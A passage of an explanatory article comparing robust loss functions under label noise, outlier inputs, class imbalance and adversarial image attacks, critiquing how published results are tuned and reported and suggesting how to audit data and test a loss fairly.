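| Squared error | 14 | 7 | 70.1 | 81.4 |
| C-Loss | 11 | 4 | 73.0 | 82.8 |
| QMEE | 1 | 5 | 66.3 | 82.4 |
| RMEE | 82 | 32 | 73.3 | 83.9 |

The reversal on the credit data is unusual. In the same two conditions, cross-entropy goes from best to worst on only one other dataset, where the task is to tell whether an iris flower is of the species *setosa*. On most datasets, a bounded loss helped against both kinds of corruption. C-Loss beat cross-entropy in about 80% of the input conditions and 63% of the label conditions.

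The choice of loss matters more in the test with extreme inputs than in the test with wrong labels. RMEE leads cross-entropy by 9 points in the first and by 2.5 points in the second. Part of this difference comes from the severity of the tests, since the first corrupts 40% of all inputs and the second corrupts only 30% of one class's labels.

The number of wins also overstates RMEE's advantage. With the most extreme inputs, its mean lead over C-Loss is only 0.3 points. Two of the ten datasets use the same balance-scale records, one labeled by whether the scale tips left and the other by whether it tips right, and they account for 23 of RMEE's 82 wins on corrupted inputs. Cross-entropy's wins are also concentrated, with 11 of the 24 coming from the *setosa* data, where a flat boundary separates the classes perfectly.

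### Label noise and attacked training images

Jana and Ghosh tested their S-divergence loss on larger image collections in March 2026. For label noise, they flipped 10% to 50% of the training labels uniformly in MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10, and measured accuracy on clean held-out images.

The researchers used a small separate network, trained on clean digits with cross-entropy, to make the attacks for the networks they trained only on attacked digits. The table compares one result from each experiment, in percent. Projected gradient descent (PGD) could change each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1.

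| Loss | Fashion-MNIST, 50% of training labels wrong | Clean MNIST digits, after training on PGD images |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 62.0 | 65.2 |
| MAE | 71.8 | 60.1 |
| GCE (q = 0.7) | 83.4 | 59.9 |
| S-divergence (β = 0.1, λ = −1) | 82.1 | 58.2 |
| S-divergence (β = 0.1, λ = −0.7) | 73.9 | 58.8 |
| S-divergence (β = 0.1, λ = −0.5) | 62.1 | 59.4 |
| S-divergence (β = 0.3, λ = 0) | 61.6 | 64.4 |

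The losses that resist wrong labels best do worse than cross-entropy after training on attacked images, probably because there was no clean majority of images for a robust loss to favour. If so, giving less weight to the images that fit worst only wastes data. The results in the two columns come from different images and networks, and again include no spreads.

Jana and Ghosh write that their loss slightly improved clean accuracy over cross-entropy in the PGD experiment, reaching 65.8% at β = 1 and λ = 0. But in their results table, accuracy at that setting is below 59%, and none of the 30 settings matches cross-entropy's 65.2%.

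The S-divergence did better with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). After training on FGSM images, its best setting reached 92.4% on clean digits, compared with 90.7% for cross-entropy. But this was the best of 30 settings, at β = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, far from the range that Jana and Ghosh recommend. Within that range, accuracy was between 90.8% and 91.1%. At β = 0.7 and λ = 0.5, close to the best setting for FGSM, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST with half the labels wrong was 61.7%, no better than with cross-entropy. The S-divergence can be used for both kinds of corruption, but each needs different settings.

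A third attack, Carlini–Wagner, probably did not test the losses' robustness. For every loss, accuracy is the same on clean and attacked digits to four decimal places, and it nearly always matches the accuracy after training on clean digits, so the attack must have left the images almost unchanged.

The recommended range isn't entirely safe for label noise either. In the table, β = 0.1 and λ = −0.5, at the edge of the range, gives no protection when half the labels are wrong. On CIFAR-10, β = 0.05 and λ = −1 scored 36.9% with 10% label noise but 53.9% with 40%. More noise shouldn't help, so training probably failed altogether in some of the six cross-validation runs with 10% noise.

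### Attacks on the finished network

*No Unique Minimizer, No Problem* (Majumdar, Deo and colleagues, August 2026) compared the S-divergence loss with eight others, including cross-entropy, MAE and GCE. Abhik Ghosh co-wrote both this paper and the one on rSDNet. The main tests used small transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two medical collections, PathMNIST (colon tissue) and DermaMNIST (skin lesions).

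Majumdar and colleagues trained the networks on clean images and then attacked them with FGSM, which shifts every pixel by the same amount, ε. The largest ε was 8/255, or about 0.03, a tenth of what Jana and Ghosh allowed. They used the gradient of cross-entropy to choose the direction of each shift, regardless of the training loss. This makes no difference for GCE and MAE, because their gradients are positive multiples of the cross-entropy gradient and FGSM uses only the signs.

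The results depended heavily on the dataset. On MNIST, GCE was the most robust at the largest ε, followed by the S-divergence loss, whose accuracy fell from 97.9% on clean digits to 80.6%. On DermaMNIST, the S-divergence loss had the highest accuracy under attack. On PathMNIST, accuracy collapsed with every loss.

With up to 40% of the training labels wrong, accuracy on PathMNIST hardly changed for most of the losses. Accuracy with MAE fell to 48.8% when 10% of the labels were wrong but partly recovered at higher rates, which looks more like unstable training than an effect of the noise. The same losses failed against a small change to the inputs, even though the kind of network and the images were the same.

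#### What a single-step attack can show

FGSM takes only one step, but in a deep network the slope of the loss can change along the way. Suppose that shifting one pixel by d changes the loss by d − 15d². The slope at d = 0 is positive, so with ε = 0.1 FGSM shifts the pixel up by 0.1, which lowers the loss by 0.05 instead of raising it. An attack that takes steps of 0.01 and checks the slope each time would settle near d = 0.03, where the loss is about 0.017 higher than at the start.

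A network that fails against FGSM is therefore certainly vulnerable, but one that withstands it may still fail against a longer search. This makes the PathMNIST result strong evidence of vulnerability. The 80.6% accuracy on MNIST is much weaker evidence of robustness, since PGD with the same ε could lower it considerably. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend testing with PGD.

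#### Why the two papers disagree

Jana and Ghosh conclude that their loss gives stable protection against several attacks, but Majumdar and colleagues conclude that robust losses without adversarial training don't protect against attacks. They disagree mostly because they tested different things.

In the March experiments, the networks trained on attacked images and then classified more images from the same attack. The attacks used a different network, so they did not target the specific weaknesses of the networks being tested. The task may even have become easier than classifying ordinary digits. After training on PGD images, cross-entropy scored 99.5% on attacked digits, while a network trained on clean digits scored 98.2% on clean ones. Such an attack normally uses the correct label to choose its changes, so the changes can leave a pattern that reveals the label.

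In the August experiments, the networks were trained without any attacked images. This setup is closer to what people usually mean by resistance to attacks, and only the August paper supports a conclusion about whether the loss alone provides that resistance.

The two papers also disagree about how to set λ. Majumdar and colleagues found that training was more stable and accurate with λ at −0.4 or above, which is outside the range that Jana and Ghosh recommend. A setting that protects a small network from wrong labels can stop a transformer from learning. At λ = −0.8, four of the five networks that Majumdar and colleagues trained on DermaMNIST predicted the same class for every image.

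The S-divergence result reported for each medical dataset is the best of 17 settings, chosen by test accuracy. On clean data, it led by 0.5 points on PathMNIST and 0.1 points on DermaMNIST, and choosing the best of 17 settings this way could easily produce leads of that size.

### Wrong labels in training and damaged images in use

A model can also learn from wrong labels and then receive damaged inputs once it is in use. Otstot, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested this combination in *AUGLOSS* by training networks on images with wrong labels, then measuring the error on test images with 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, snow and digital noise.

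They trained with and without AugMix, a data augmentation method that makes two altered versions of each training image by blending the results of operations such as rotation and contrast changes. AugMix also adds a penalty to the loss when the network's predictions for the original and the altered versions differ.

One of the losses, α-loss, is (α/(α − 1))·(1 − p^(1−1/α)). When α is above 1, it equals GCE with q = 1 − 1/α. The table shows the average error in percent on damaged CIFAR-10 images after training with uniform label noise.

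| Training labels | Cross-entropy | GCE | Cross-entropy with AugMix | GCE with AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 27.57 | 28.43 | 12.62 | 12.55 |
| 40% wrong | 50.94 | 35.16 | 26.46 | 15.10 |

When the labels are correct, changing the loss doesn't reduce the error on damaged images, but AugMix more than halves it. When 40% of the labels are wrong, changing the loss to GCE removes about 16 points of error, AugMix alone removes about 24, and the two together remove about 36, nearly the sum of the two. The loss seems to help with damaged images only by limiting the harm from the wrong labels.

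Otstot and colleagues also tested focal loss, −(1 − p)^γ·ln p, and a weighted sum of normalized cross-entropy and MAE. No loss was best in every case. They tuned all three on uniform noise and reused the settings for other kinds of noise, so the other results are a fair test of how well the settings carry over.

Each error is a mean over three runs, and the standard deviations indicate which differences are likely to be real. On CIFAR-100 with AugMix and 40% of the labels changed to a similar class, focal loss had an error of 45.5% and GCE 45.7%. The standard deviations were about 0.3 points, so neither loss was clearly better. With AugMix and the worst of the human labels for CIFAR-10, the differences were clear: the weighted sum had an error of 18.1%, GCE 21.3% and focal loss 24.3%. With the majority labels for the same images, GCE was best at 13.1% and the weighted sum was last of the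 three at 13.7%.

Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network already fits well, which is nearly the reverse of what GCE does, so it is a strange candidate for a robust loss. It was best on CIFAR-100 with AugMix even when every label was correct, so its good results there with a little label noise may have nothing to do with robustness. With 40% uniform label noise, its error was 52.1%, slightly higher than cross-entropy's 51.7%.

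## How class imbalance and contamination rates mislead

Suppose a clinic has records of 900 healthy patients and 100 infected ones. If a clerk marks 10% of the healthy patients as infected, the records contain 190 "infected" labels, and 90 of them (47%) are false. If the clerk instead marks 10% of the infected patients as healthy, the records contain 910 "healthy" labels, and only 10 of them (about 1%) are false. A paper could describe either data set as having "10% noise". The table shows two more ways to get the same figure.

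| Labels flipped | False among all labels | False among "infected" labels | False among "healthy" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of healthy patients | 9% | 47% (90 of 190) | 0% |
| 10% of infected patients | 1% | 0% | 1.1% (10 of 910) |
| 10% of each group | 10% | 50% (90 of 180) | 1.2% (10 of 820) |
| 10% of infected patients and an equal number of healthy ones | 2% | 10% (10 of 100) | 1.1% (10 of 900) |

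The harm these labels do depends on the training method. If the readings separate the two groups perfectly, at least 90% of the labels in each group are still right in all four cases, and a good model can learn the correct label for each group despite the errors. But people often give a rare class extra weight to offset its small share of the data. With a weight of 9 on every "infected" label, which cancels the true imbalance, the 90 false labels in the first row count as much as the 810 correct labels on the other healthy patients, so the training loss no longer favors predicting "healthy" for a healthy patient.

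*On the intrinsic robustness to noise of some leading classifiers* (2020) cites an earlier study's finding that noise in the minority class is far more critical than noise in the majority class. That is plausible if both classes have the same number of wrong labels. Flipping 50 labels among the 100 infected patients makes half of their labels wrong, so the model can only guess, while flipping 50 among the 900 healthy patients affects fewer than 6% of them. The comparison is less clear if both classes have the same percentage of wrong labels, because 10% of the healthy patients is nine times as many people as 10% of the infected patients. "Noise in the minority class" is also ambiguous, since it could mean infected patients labeled healthy or healthy patients labeled infected.

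With many classes, a single overall rate hides even more. *CARE* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) used a version of CIFAR-100 whose largest class had ten times as many images as its smallest. When half of all labels were wrong, the share was 36.0% in the largest classes, 56.9% in the medium-sized ones and 72.8% in the smallest.

The paper also compares several ways of correcting the labels before training. The next table shows test accuracy in percent for each group of classes. The first two corrections use an earlier method with different settings, and the third is the paper's own method.

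| Training labels | False labels overall | Largest classes | Medium | Smallest | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0% | 86.2 | 84.9 | 82.9 | 84.8 |
| Uncorrected | 50% | 79.6 | 79.9 | 78.8 | 79.5 |
| Earlier method, first setting | 24% | 80.6 | 79.7 | 78.2 | 79.6 |
| Earlier method, second setting | 25% | 77.0 | 76.5 | 77.0 | 76.8 |
| CARE | 28% | 81.4 | 80.9 | 80.2 | 80.9 |

The first two corrections both halved the noise rate, but the first gained 0.1 points and the second lost 2.7. CARE left more false labels than either but gave the best result. Li, Ling and colleagues attribute this to how well each method corrected the rare classes. They trained with logit adjustment, a form of cross-entropy that adds the logarithm of each class's frequency to its score during training. A correction that leaves the wrong number of labels in the rare classes therefore changes the loss as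 well as the labels.

### Which class loses its labels

The direction of the label flips can also change which loss looks best. In their study of RMEE, Li and colleagues flipped labels in one class at a time. Their liver-disorder data have 200 examples in one class and 145 in the other. The table shows percentage accuracy on clean test data.

| Share of the class flipped | Larger class flipped: cross-entropy | Larger class flipped: RMEE | Smaller class flipped: cross-entropy | Smaller class flipped: RMEE |
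|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66.9 | 72.0 | 69.2 | 69.9 |
| 20% | 63.3 | 67.2 | 68.2 | 66.0 |
| 30% | 57.4 | 58.2 | 65.1 | 61.7 |

At 20% contamination, RMEE beats cross-entropy by about 4 points when the flipped labels come from the larger class and loses by about 2 points when they come from the smaller one. Averaging the two cases would give RMEE a lead of 0.9 points and hide the fact that the better loss depends on which class the flipped labels come from.

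Class sizes probably explain part of the pattern. Flipping 20% of the larger class's labels changes the recorded sizes from 200 and 145 to 160 and 185, so the smaller class looks larger in training. A model that favours the more common label then favours the class that is actually smaller. Flipping 20% of the smaller class's labels gives 229 and 116, and favouring the more common label lowers test accuracy much less. This could explain why cross-entropy does better in the second case, but not why RMEE does slightly worse. Li and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so their results don't show which class RMEE got wrong.

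The liver data don't establish a general rule either. In the study's data on 440 wholesale customers, 298 were in one class and 142 in the other. Cross-entropy scored 85.7% when 30% of the larger class had false labels and 79.4% when 30% of the smaller class did, even though the second case had fewer than half as many false labels.

### The majority baseline

The majority baseline is the accuracy a model gets by always predicting the most common class. For the clinic with 900 healthy patients and 100 infected ones, this baseline is 90%. A model that finds 80 of the infected patients but raises 100 false alarms has an accuracy of only 88%, although it is more useful to the clinic than a model that finds none.

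For the liver data, always predicting the larger class gives a baseline accuracy of 200/345, or 58.0%. When Li and colleagues replaced 40% of the training inputs with outliers of variance 1,000, the five losses scored between 52.5% and 57.8%. Squared error scored highest, but it was still below the baseline, so this win isn't evidence of robustness. The same thing happened at a variance of 300. These two conditions are among squared error's 14 wins on corrupted inputs.

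Across all ten of the study's data sets, always predicting the larger class would have scored 60.4% on average at the same extreme setting, less than 4 points below cross-entropy's 64.2%. On seven of the ten, cross-entropy was within 2 points of this baseline. RMEE's 9-point lead over cross-entropy therefore mostly reflects that training often failed with cross-entropy but less often with RMEE.

A model that always predicts one class can look robust because its test accuracy is the same whether 0% or 40% of the training labels are wrong. A flat line on a plot of accuracy against label noise may therefore mean either that the model resists noise or that it has learned nothing.

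DermaMNIST, the skin-lesion collection that Majumdar and colleagues used, has a baseline of 66.88%. With clean labels, MAE scored exactly 66.88%, and GCE and truncated GCE scored 66.93%. Majumdar and colleagues interpret all three results as constant predictions. The two at 66.93% can't be quite constant, but they beat the baseline by only one of the 2,005 test images. Cross-entropy had the best result in the comparison, 73.22%, which is only about 6 points above the baseline, so on a scale from 0 to 100 a failed loss looks only slightly worse than a good one.

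A constant prediction can be a class other than the most common one. Majumdar and colleagues also tested a loss from *Introducing Fractional Classification Loss for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025), which scored 9.80% on MNIST. That matches the share of zeros among the test digits, while the most common digit, 1, makes up 11.35%. The failure is obvious here because the ten classes are similar in size, so any constant prediction scores near 10%.

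### How a robust loss can suppress a rare class

Robust losses reduce the influence of examples whose labels have low probability under the model. These include mislabeled examples, but they can also include correctly labeled examples from a rare class.

Suppose a model for the 900 healthy and 100 infected patients hasn't yet learned to use the readings and gives everyone the same probability of infection. Cross-entropy is lowest when this probability is 10%. Each infected patient then pulls the score up with a strength of 0.9 and each healthy patient pulls it down with a strength of 0.1, so the upward and downward pulls each total 90.

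With GCE at q = 0.7, the multiplier p^q is 0.20 for the infected patients and 0.93 for the healthy ones. The totals become 18 upwards and 84 downwards, so the probability of infection keeps falling. In general, GCE is lowest when

predicted odds = (true odds)^(1/(1 − q)).

The true odds here are 1 to 9, and raising 1/9 to the power 3.33 gives a predicted probability of about 0.07%. The multiplier for an infected patient is then 0.006, so the rare class has almost no influence when the model must learn what distinguishes it. With MAE, the predicted probability falls towards zero.

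A model can recover from this if the readings separate the groups, because the infected patients' small gradients all push it to use the readings in the same way and may eventually add up. But the learning rate may decay before that happens, as it does with MAE on CIFAR-100, which has many classes. *Enhancing Noise-Robust Losses for Large-Scale Noisy Data Learning* (2023) points out that which examples a bounded loss effectively treats as outliers depends on the number of classes. By the same reasoning, it also depends on how common each class is.

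The formula also applies to a model that uses the readings well. If patients with certain readings have a 30% risk of infection, the prediction that minimizes GCE for them is 5.6%, and the one that minimizes MAE is 0%. Both losses lead to the same decision as cross-entropy at a 50% cutoff, so accuracy is unaffected. But a clinic that wants to examine everyone with a risk above 20% would miss these patients, who are likely to account for many of the infections when the disease is rare.

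#### Evidence from studies that report results by class

Many methods for noisy labels keep only the training examples with a small loss, assuming that a large loss indicates a false label. A robust loss does something similar but gradually, by reducing the influence of examples with large losses. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Long-Tailed Learning Under Label Noise*, found that keeping only small-loss examples works badly when class sizes differ greatly, because networks learn the common classes first and tend to misclassify rare-class examples as common ones. Correctly labeled examples in rare classes therefore have large losses too. *Label-Noise Learning with Intrinsically Long-Tailed Data* (2022) likewise reports that cross-entropy hardly separates these examples from mislabeled ones.

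The next table shows some of their CIFAR-100 results, in percent. Half of the training labels are wrong, and the largest class is 100 times the size of the smallest. "Many" classes have more than 100 training images each, and "few" classes have fewer than 20. Deferred reweighting gives rare classes more weight late in training. Soft labels replace each suspicious label with a mixture of the recorded label and the predictions of two classifiers.

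| Training method | Many | Medium | Few | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32.06 | 7.89 | 0.04 | 14.23 |
| Cross-entropy, deferred reweighting | 23.77 | 14.53 | 3.41 | 14.76 |
| Soft labels | 37.20 | 15.97 | 1.74 | 19.56 |
| Soft labels, deferred reweighting | 30.94 | 21.32 | 6.22 | 20.61 |

With plain cross-entropy, accuracy on the rarest classes is 0.04%, far below the 1% expected from random guessing among 100 classes. Reweighting raises overall accuracy by only half a point, but it cuts accuracy on the common classes by 8 points and nearly doubles it on the medium-sized ones. Judged only by overall accuracy, in the last column, the first two methods look almost the same.

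To find false labels, Wei and colleagues measure how far an example's features lie from the average for its recorded class, and compare that distance only with those of other examples in the class. A randomly chosen mislabeled example was farther from the average than a randomly chosen correctly labeled one 92% of the time in the common classes but only 74% in the rare ones. So this method also works less well in rare classes, though still much better than the 50% expected by chance.

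*An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021) isolates the effect of imbalance by comparing two-class data sets of the same total size but with different shares of the majority class. Noisy labels reduced performance more when the classes were more imbalanced. The study used measures based on precision and recall, so the high accuracy a model can get by always predicting the majority class couldn't hide the drop.

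None of these studies compares bounded losses class by class. The best evidence that such losses suppress rare classes is indirect evidence from Majumdar and colleagues. GCE trained normally on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and PathMNIST, where the classes are fairly even in size, and failed only on DermaMNIST, where one class makes up two thirds of the images. The S-divergence loss with λ = −0.8, which is close to GCE with q = 0.8, also failed on DermaMNIST. Imbalance may not be the only cause, because the data sets also differ in other ways, such as the number of training images.

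### When the best loss changes with severity

The ranking of losses can depend on how extreme the corruption is, even when the class sizes and contamination rate are fixed. The clearest case in the RMEE study is the *setosa* data, where 50 of the 150 iris flowers are *setosa*. The table shows test accuracy in percent with 20% of the training inputs replaced.

| Variance of the replaced inputs | Cross-entropy | Squared error | C-Loss | RMEE |
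|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.7 | 98.5 |
| 20 | 99.6 | 99.1 | 99.0 | 97.6 |
| 50 | 99.8 | 98.9 | 98.2 | 98.0 |
| 100 | 99.8 | 98.1 | 97.1 | 97.3 |
| 300 | 97.8 | 98.8 | 97.7 | 97.6 |
| 1,000 | 83.2 | 98.1 | 96.6 | 94.7 |

Up to a variance of 100, cross-entropy is the best of the four losses and shows almost no sign of trouble. By 1,000 it is the worst, about 15 points behind squared error. Testing only mild outliers would not have revealed this reversal, and testing only the most extreme ones would have missed cross-entropy's slight advantage under ordinary conditions.

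With 40% of the inputs replaced, the change comes at a lower variance. Squared error already leads cross-entropy at a variance of 50, by 98.6% to 97.1%. RMEE is best at 300. QMEE is best at 1,000, scoring 79.6% against a baseline of 66.7%, but it wins none of the study's other 119 input conditions. Four of the five losses are therefore best under some condition on the same 150 flowers.

Imbalance can also reverse a ranking. Li, Ling and colleagues compared ordinary logit adjustment with a "robust" version that first corrects the labels and then recounts the classes. With 50% label noise and a tenfold difference between the largest and smallest classes, the robust version scored 80.7% and the ordinary version 79.5%. With a hundredfold difference, the robust version scored 66.7% and the ordinary version 75.3%. They suggest that the robust version falls behind because its corrections don't account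 for class size.

In the same hundredfold case, plain cross-entropy scored 63.8%, 11.5 points below ordinary logit adjustment. In the tenfold case, the gap was only 2.3 points. On badly imbalanced data, correcting for class size may therefore matter more than the choice between robust losses.

### How published results hide these changes

#### Choosing new settings for each condition

Many robust losses have adjustable settings. *Introducing Fractional Classification Loss for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* notes that people usually choose them by trial and error because they don't know the noise level in advance. A researcher who adds the noise does know it, and can choose the best setting for each noise rate. A plot of the results then shows the best member of a family of losses at every point. Someone with one data set and an unknown noise rate can use only one member, and its accuracy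 may fall below that of cross-entropy even if the plotted curve never does.

Majumdar and colleagues' tuning results show how much can depend on this choice, although they vary the data set instead of the noise rate. The table gives the test accuracy (%) of the S-divergence loss on clean data at all 17 settings. For comparison, cross-entropy scored 83.02% on PathMNIST and 73.22% on DermaMNIST.

| β | PathMNIST, λ = −0.8 | λ = −0.4 | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | DermaMNIST, λ = −0.8 | λ = −0.4 | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 |
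|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 77.87 | 83.23 | 83.68 | – | 66.88 | 71.42 | 72.87 | – |
| 0.05 | 82.60 | 84.11 | 82.10 | – | 66.88 | 71.57 | 72.32 | – |
| 0.10 | 81.52 | 83.69 | 82.06 | – | 66.88 | 73.32 | 72.07 | – |
| 0.20 | 82.45 | 82.41 | 83.33 | 82.59 | 67.13 | 72.87 | 71.77 | 71.57 |
| 0.50 | 81.66 | 82.62 | 82.63 | 82.60 | 66.88 | 70.52 | 71.12 | 71.47 |

The S-divergence loss's reported lead on each data set comes from the setting that did best on that data set. Only 5 of the 17 settings beat cross-entropy on PathMNIST, and only one does on DermaMNIST, where it classifies two more test images correctly. The median setting does worse than cross-entropy on both data sets.

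The best β also differs between the two datasets. Someone who tuned the loss on PathMNIST would choose β = 0.05 and λ = −0.4, but this setting scores 71.57% on DermaMNIST, 1.65 points below cross-entropy. The best setting for DermaMNIST does beat cross-entropy on PathMNIST. The table gives one result per setting and no measure of spread, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

#### Leaving out failed runs

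Majumdar and colleagues omit the methods that gave constant predictions from their plots of accuracy under label noise and under attack. They disclose this in the captions, but a reader who looks only at the curves sees a comparison among the losses that worked. The omitted losses are the ones a user most needs to know about. If a loss trains well at 10% noise but fails at 30%, leaving it out hides that it falls behind the others as noise increases.

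The S-divergence loss also had convergence problems on DermaMNIST at intermediate noise rates, but it reached the highest accuracy of any loss at 40% noise. If we looked only at the 40% results, it would seem like the best choice for noisy data, but a user whose labels are 20% wrong might get a model that has learned little.

An average over training runs can also hide failures. Suppose a loss reaches 75% on DermaMNIST in three runs and collapses to the baseline of 66.88% in two more. Its mean over all five runs is 71.8%, below cross-entropy's 73.2%. If the researcher discards the two collapsed runs as technical faults, the loss appears to beat cross-entropy by almost 2 points.

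Failures can be harder to recognise on text data. Majumdar and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with the answers "yes", "no" and "maybe". They reported no results for four of the nine losses, including GCE, because of convergence problems. Of the others, MAE scored 55.3%, cross-entropy 56.0% and the S-divergence loss 58.7%. About 55% of PubMedQA's expert-labelled questions have the answer "yes", so if the validation questions have a similar mix, MAE and cross-entropy may have learned very little too.

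#### Averaging over rates

On the *setosa* data with 20% of inputs replaced, squared error has a mean accuracy of 98.7% over the six levels of severity, and cross-entropy has 96.7%. But cross-entropy is more accurate at four of the six levels, and without the two most extreme levels it also has the higher mean, at 99.7% against 98.9%. Which loss has the higher mean depends on which levels the researcher includes, and Li and colleagues had no particular reason to think that a variance of 1,000 was as likely in practice as a variance of 5.

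#### Reporting the best point in training

Researchers must also choose when to measure accuracy. Wei and colleagues report both the best accuracy during training and the accuracy at the end, so readers can check how much this choice matters. One of the losses they tested, LDAM, is designed for imbalanced classes and sets a wider margin for rarer ones. They compared it with cross-entropy on a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class was ten times the size of its smallest.

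With 20% label noise, LDAM beat cross-entropy by about 7 points when each was at its best point in training, and by 8 at the end. With 50% noise, cross-entropy won by 63.3% to 60.3% at the best points but lost by 48.4% to 59.1% at the end. The ranking therefore reverses between 20% and 50% noise only when the best points are compared. Finding the best point requires clean labelled data, so the end-of-training comparison is more realistic for someone who has only noisy labels and trains to the end.

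## Testing a loss before committing to it

Published comparisons of losses seldom use data with the same kinds of errors, error rate and class sizes as the data someone wants to train on. A small comparison on that person's own data is usually more informative. The first step is to find out what is wrong with the records.

### Auditing a random sample

Checking every label and input in a random sample of 200 records against the best evidence available gives separate estimates of how often labels and inputs are false. If 10 labels are false, the estimated rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 9%. Finding 50 false labels in 1,000 records would narrow the interval to 3.8% to 6.5%. Finding none in 200 is still consistent with a rate of nearly 2%.

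The margins are much wider for a rare class. In the clinic with 900 healthy and 100 infected patients, a clerk marked 10% of the healthy ones as infected. A random sample of 200 records contains about 38 "infected" labels, of which about 18 are false, so the interval for the share of "infected" labels that are false runs from 32% to 63%. Checking 100 records with each label would narrow it to between 38% and 57%.

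These percentages are the share of each recorded label that is wrong, but simulating the errors requires the share of each true class that gets the wrong label. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) shows that Bayes' rule converts one into the other. At the clinic, for example, 47% of "infected" labels are wrong, which converts to 10% of healthy patients being labeled "infected".

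Random sampling is a poor way to find gross input errors, because a few of them can spoil a model and a sample may miss them all. If 1% of the inputs are wrong, a random sample of 200 has a 13% chance of containing none of the errors. Inspecting the most extreme inputs in the whole file is also worthwhile, but errors found this way don't belong in the estimated error rate.

Auditors make mistakes too. If three people each mislabel 20% of two-class records independently, their majority vote is wrong about 10% of the time. *Quantity vs Quality* (2022) used handwritten digits to test whether repeated labelling is worth having fewer examples. With 20% label noise, networks reached high accuracy fastest when each image had three or five labels. However, real annotators often share the same misconceptions, and voting doesn't remove the resulting errors.

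### Finding out which part of a record is wrong

Suppose one patient has a reading of 2 and an infection, and another has a reading of −1 and is healthy. If a clerk swaps either their readings or their labels, the file contains the same two records, (−1, infected) and (2, healthy), so you can't tell from the file which were swapped. The difference doesn't affect training, but it matters for repairing the file and for knowing whether future readings will have the same fault.

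The same ambiguity exists for whole classes. One can describe noisy data as flipped labels, or as two groups of inputs that each contain some from the other class. The second description is more general, and *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019) treats class-dependent label noise as a special case of it.

Even when only the labels can be wrong, the records may not be enough to tell how many are. Suppose 70% of patients labelled "infected" have a high reading, compared with 20% of those labelled "healthy". These figures fit exactly if every label is right and the reading is a mediocre test, but also if the reading is a perfect test and 30% of the "infected" labels and 20% of the "healthy" ones are false.

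Blanchard and colleagues prove that the answer is unique if the two shares of false labels add up to less than 100% and neither true class is a mixture that includes the other. In the example, only the second explanation meets both conditions. In general, the explanation that meets both has the largest total label noise consistent with the records and the first condition, so it is safer to treat a rate estimated this way as an upper limit.

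If the noise depends on the input, the rates are even harder to recover. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) notes that identifying them from noisy examples alone requires further assumptions. *Dual T* (2020) similarly notes that, for label noise in general, one needs some knowledge of the clean labels.

Relabelling a sample supplies that knowledge, but it can mistake a corrupted input for a false label. In the swapped-readings case, an expert who sees only the reading of −1 will say "healthy", so the audit will wrongly count the original label as false. Detecting the input error requires a new measurement or the record's provenance (its history, such as the meter's own log). Provenance can also show that the errors come from one clerk, device or week.

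Distance checks, which look for inputs far from the rest, find a different set of problems. Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, separate three kinds of difficult example:

- A mislabelled example has an ordinary input, so a check on inputs alone can't find it.
- An outlier lies where clean inputs never occur.
- An atypical example is rare but valid, and lies where clean inputs occasionally occur.

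One suggestion is to consider removing outliers but to keep atypical examples, and perhaps collect more of them. In a finite data set, an outlier and an atypical example can look the same, and knowing where an example came from may be the only way to tell which it is.

Software meant to find "hard" or "bad" examples needs its own test. Seedat and colleagues surveyed 18 such methods and found that most had little quantitative testing and none had been tested on inputs far outside the data. *A noisy elephant in the room* (2024) reports that detectors of strange inputs get worse when they are built on a classifier trained with noisy labels. It is therefore sensible to measure distances on the raw inputs, or on features from a network trained without the suspect labels.

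### Writing down the plausible conditions

The next step is to list the conditions the loss might have to handle, before seeing any results. Each condition should specify where the corruption is, how common and how severe it is, which class it affects, and how large the classes are.

Suppose a clinic with equal numbers of infected and healthy patients audits 200 records. It finds 10 false labels, nine of them on infected patients marked as healthy, and one reading with a misplaced decimal point. About 9% of the infected patients are mislabelled, with an interval of 5% to 16%. A reasonable list might be:

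| Condition | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| The records as they are | The best guess |
| A further 8% of "infected" labels changed to "healthy" | Brings the error rate among infected patients to the top of its interval |
| 8% of "healthy" labels changed to "infected" | The audit may have misjudged the direction |
| 2% of readings multiplied by 10 | More of the decimal errors |
| The second and fourth conditions together | Both faults may be common |
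| The second condition with 90% of infected patients removed | The disease may be rarer at the next hospital |

The clinic can add errors to its records but can't remove the ones it hasn't found, so every test condition includes some unknown corruption. If a loss performs best both on the records as they are and when errors are about twice as common, its advantage is less likely to depend on the exact error rate.

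Choosing the new errors at random may make the test too easy. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) shows that both the number of label errors and where they lie among the inputs affect how well one can estimate the true class probabilities. If the audit's false labels come mostly from borderline readings or from one ward, the simulated errors should too.

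### Giving every candidate the same chance

The candidates should include cross-entropy and a bounded loss, each with and without the same input filter. Otherwise, a gain from filtering could be mistaken for a gain from the loss.

Each candidate loss should get the same number of tuning runs, because more runs make a high score by chance more likely. Cross-entropy lacks the extra parameters of a robust loss, so its runs can cover more learning rates, weight penalties and stopping times. If 17 settings of a loss are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the highest score will be 0.9 points too high on average. Choosing the setting on validation data and measuring it on separate test data removes this bias.

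All candidates should also train on the same corrupted records and, where possible, from the same starting weights.

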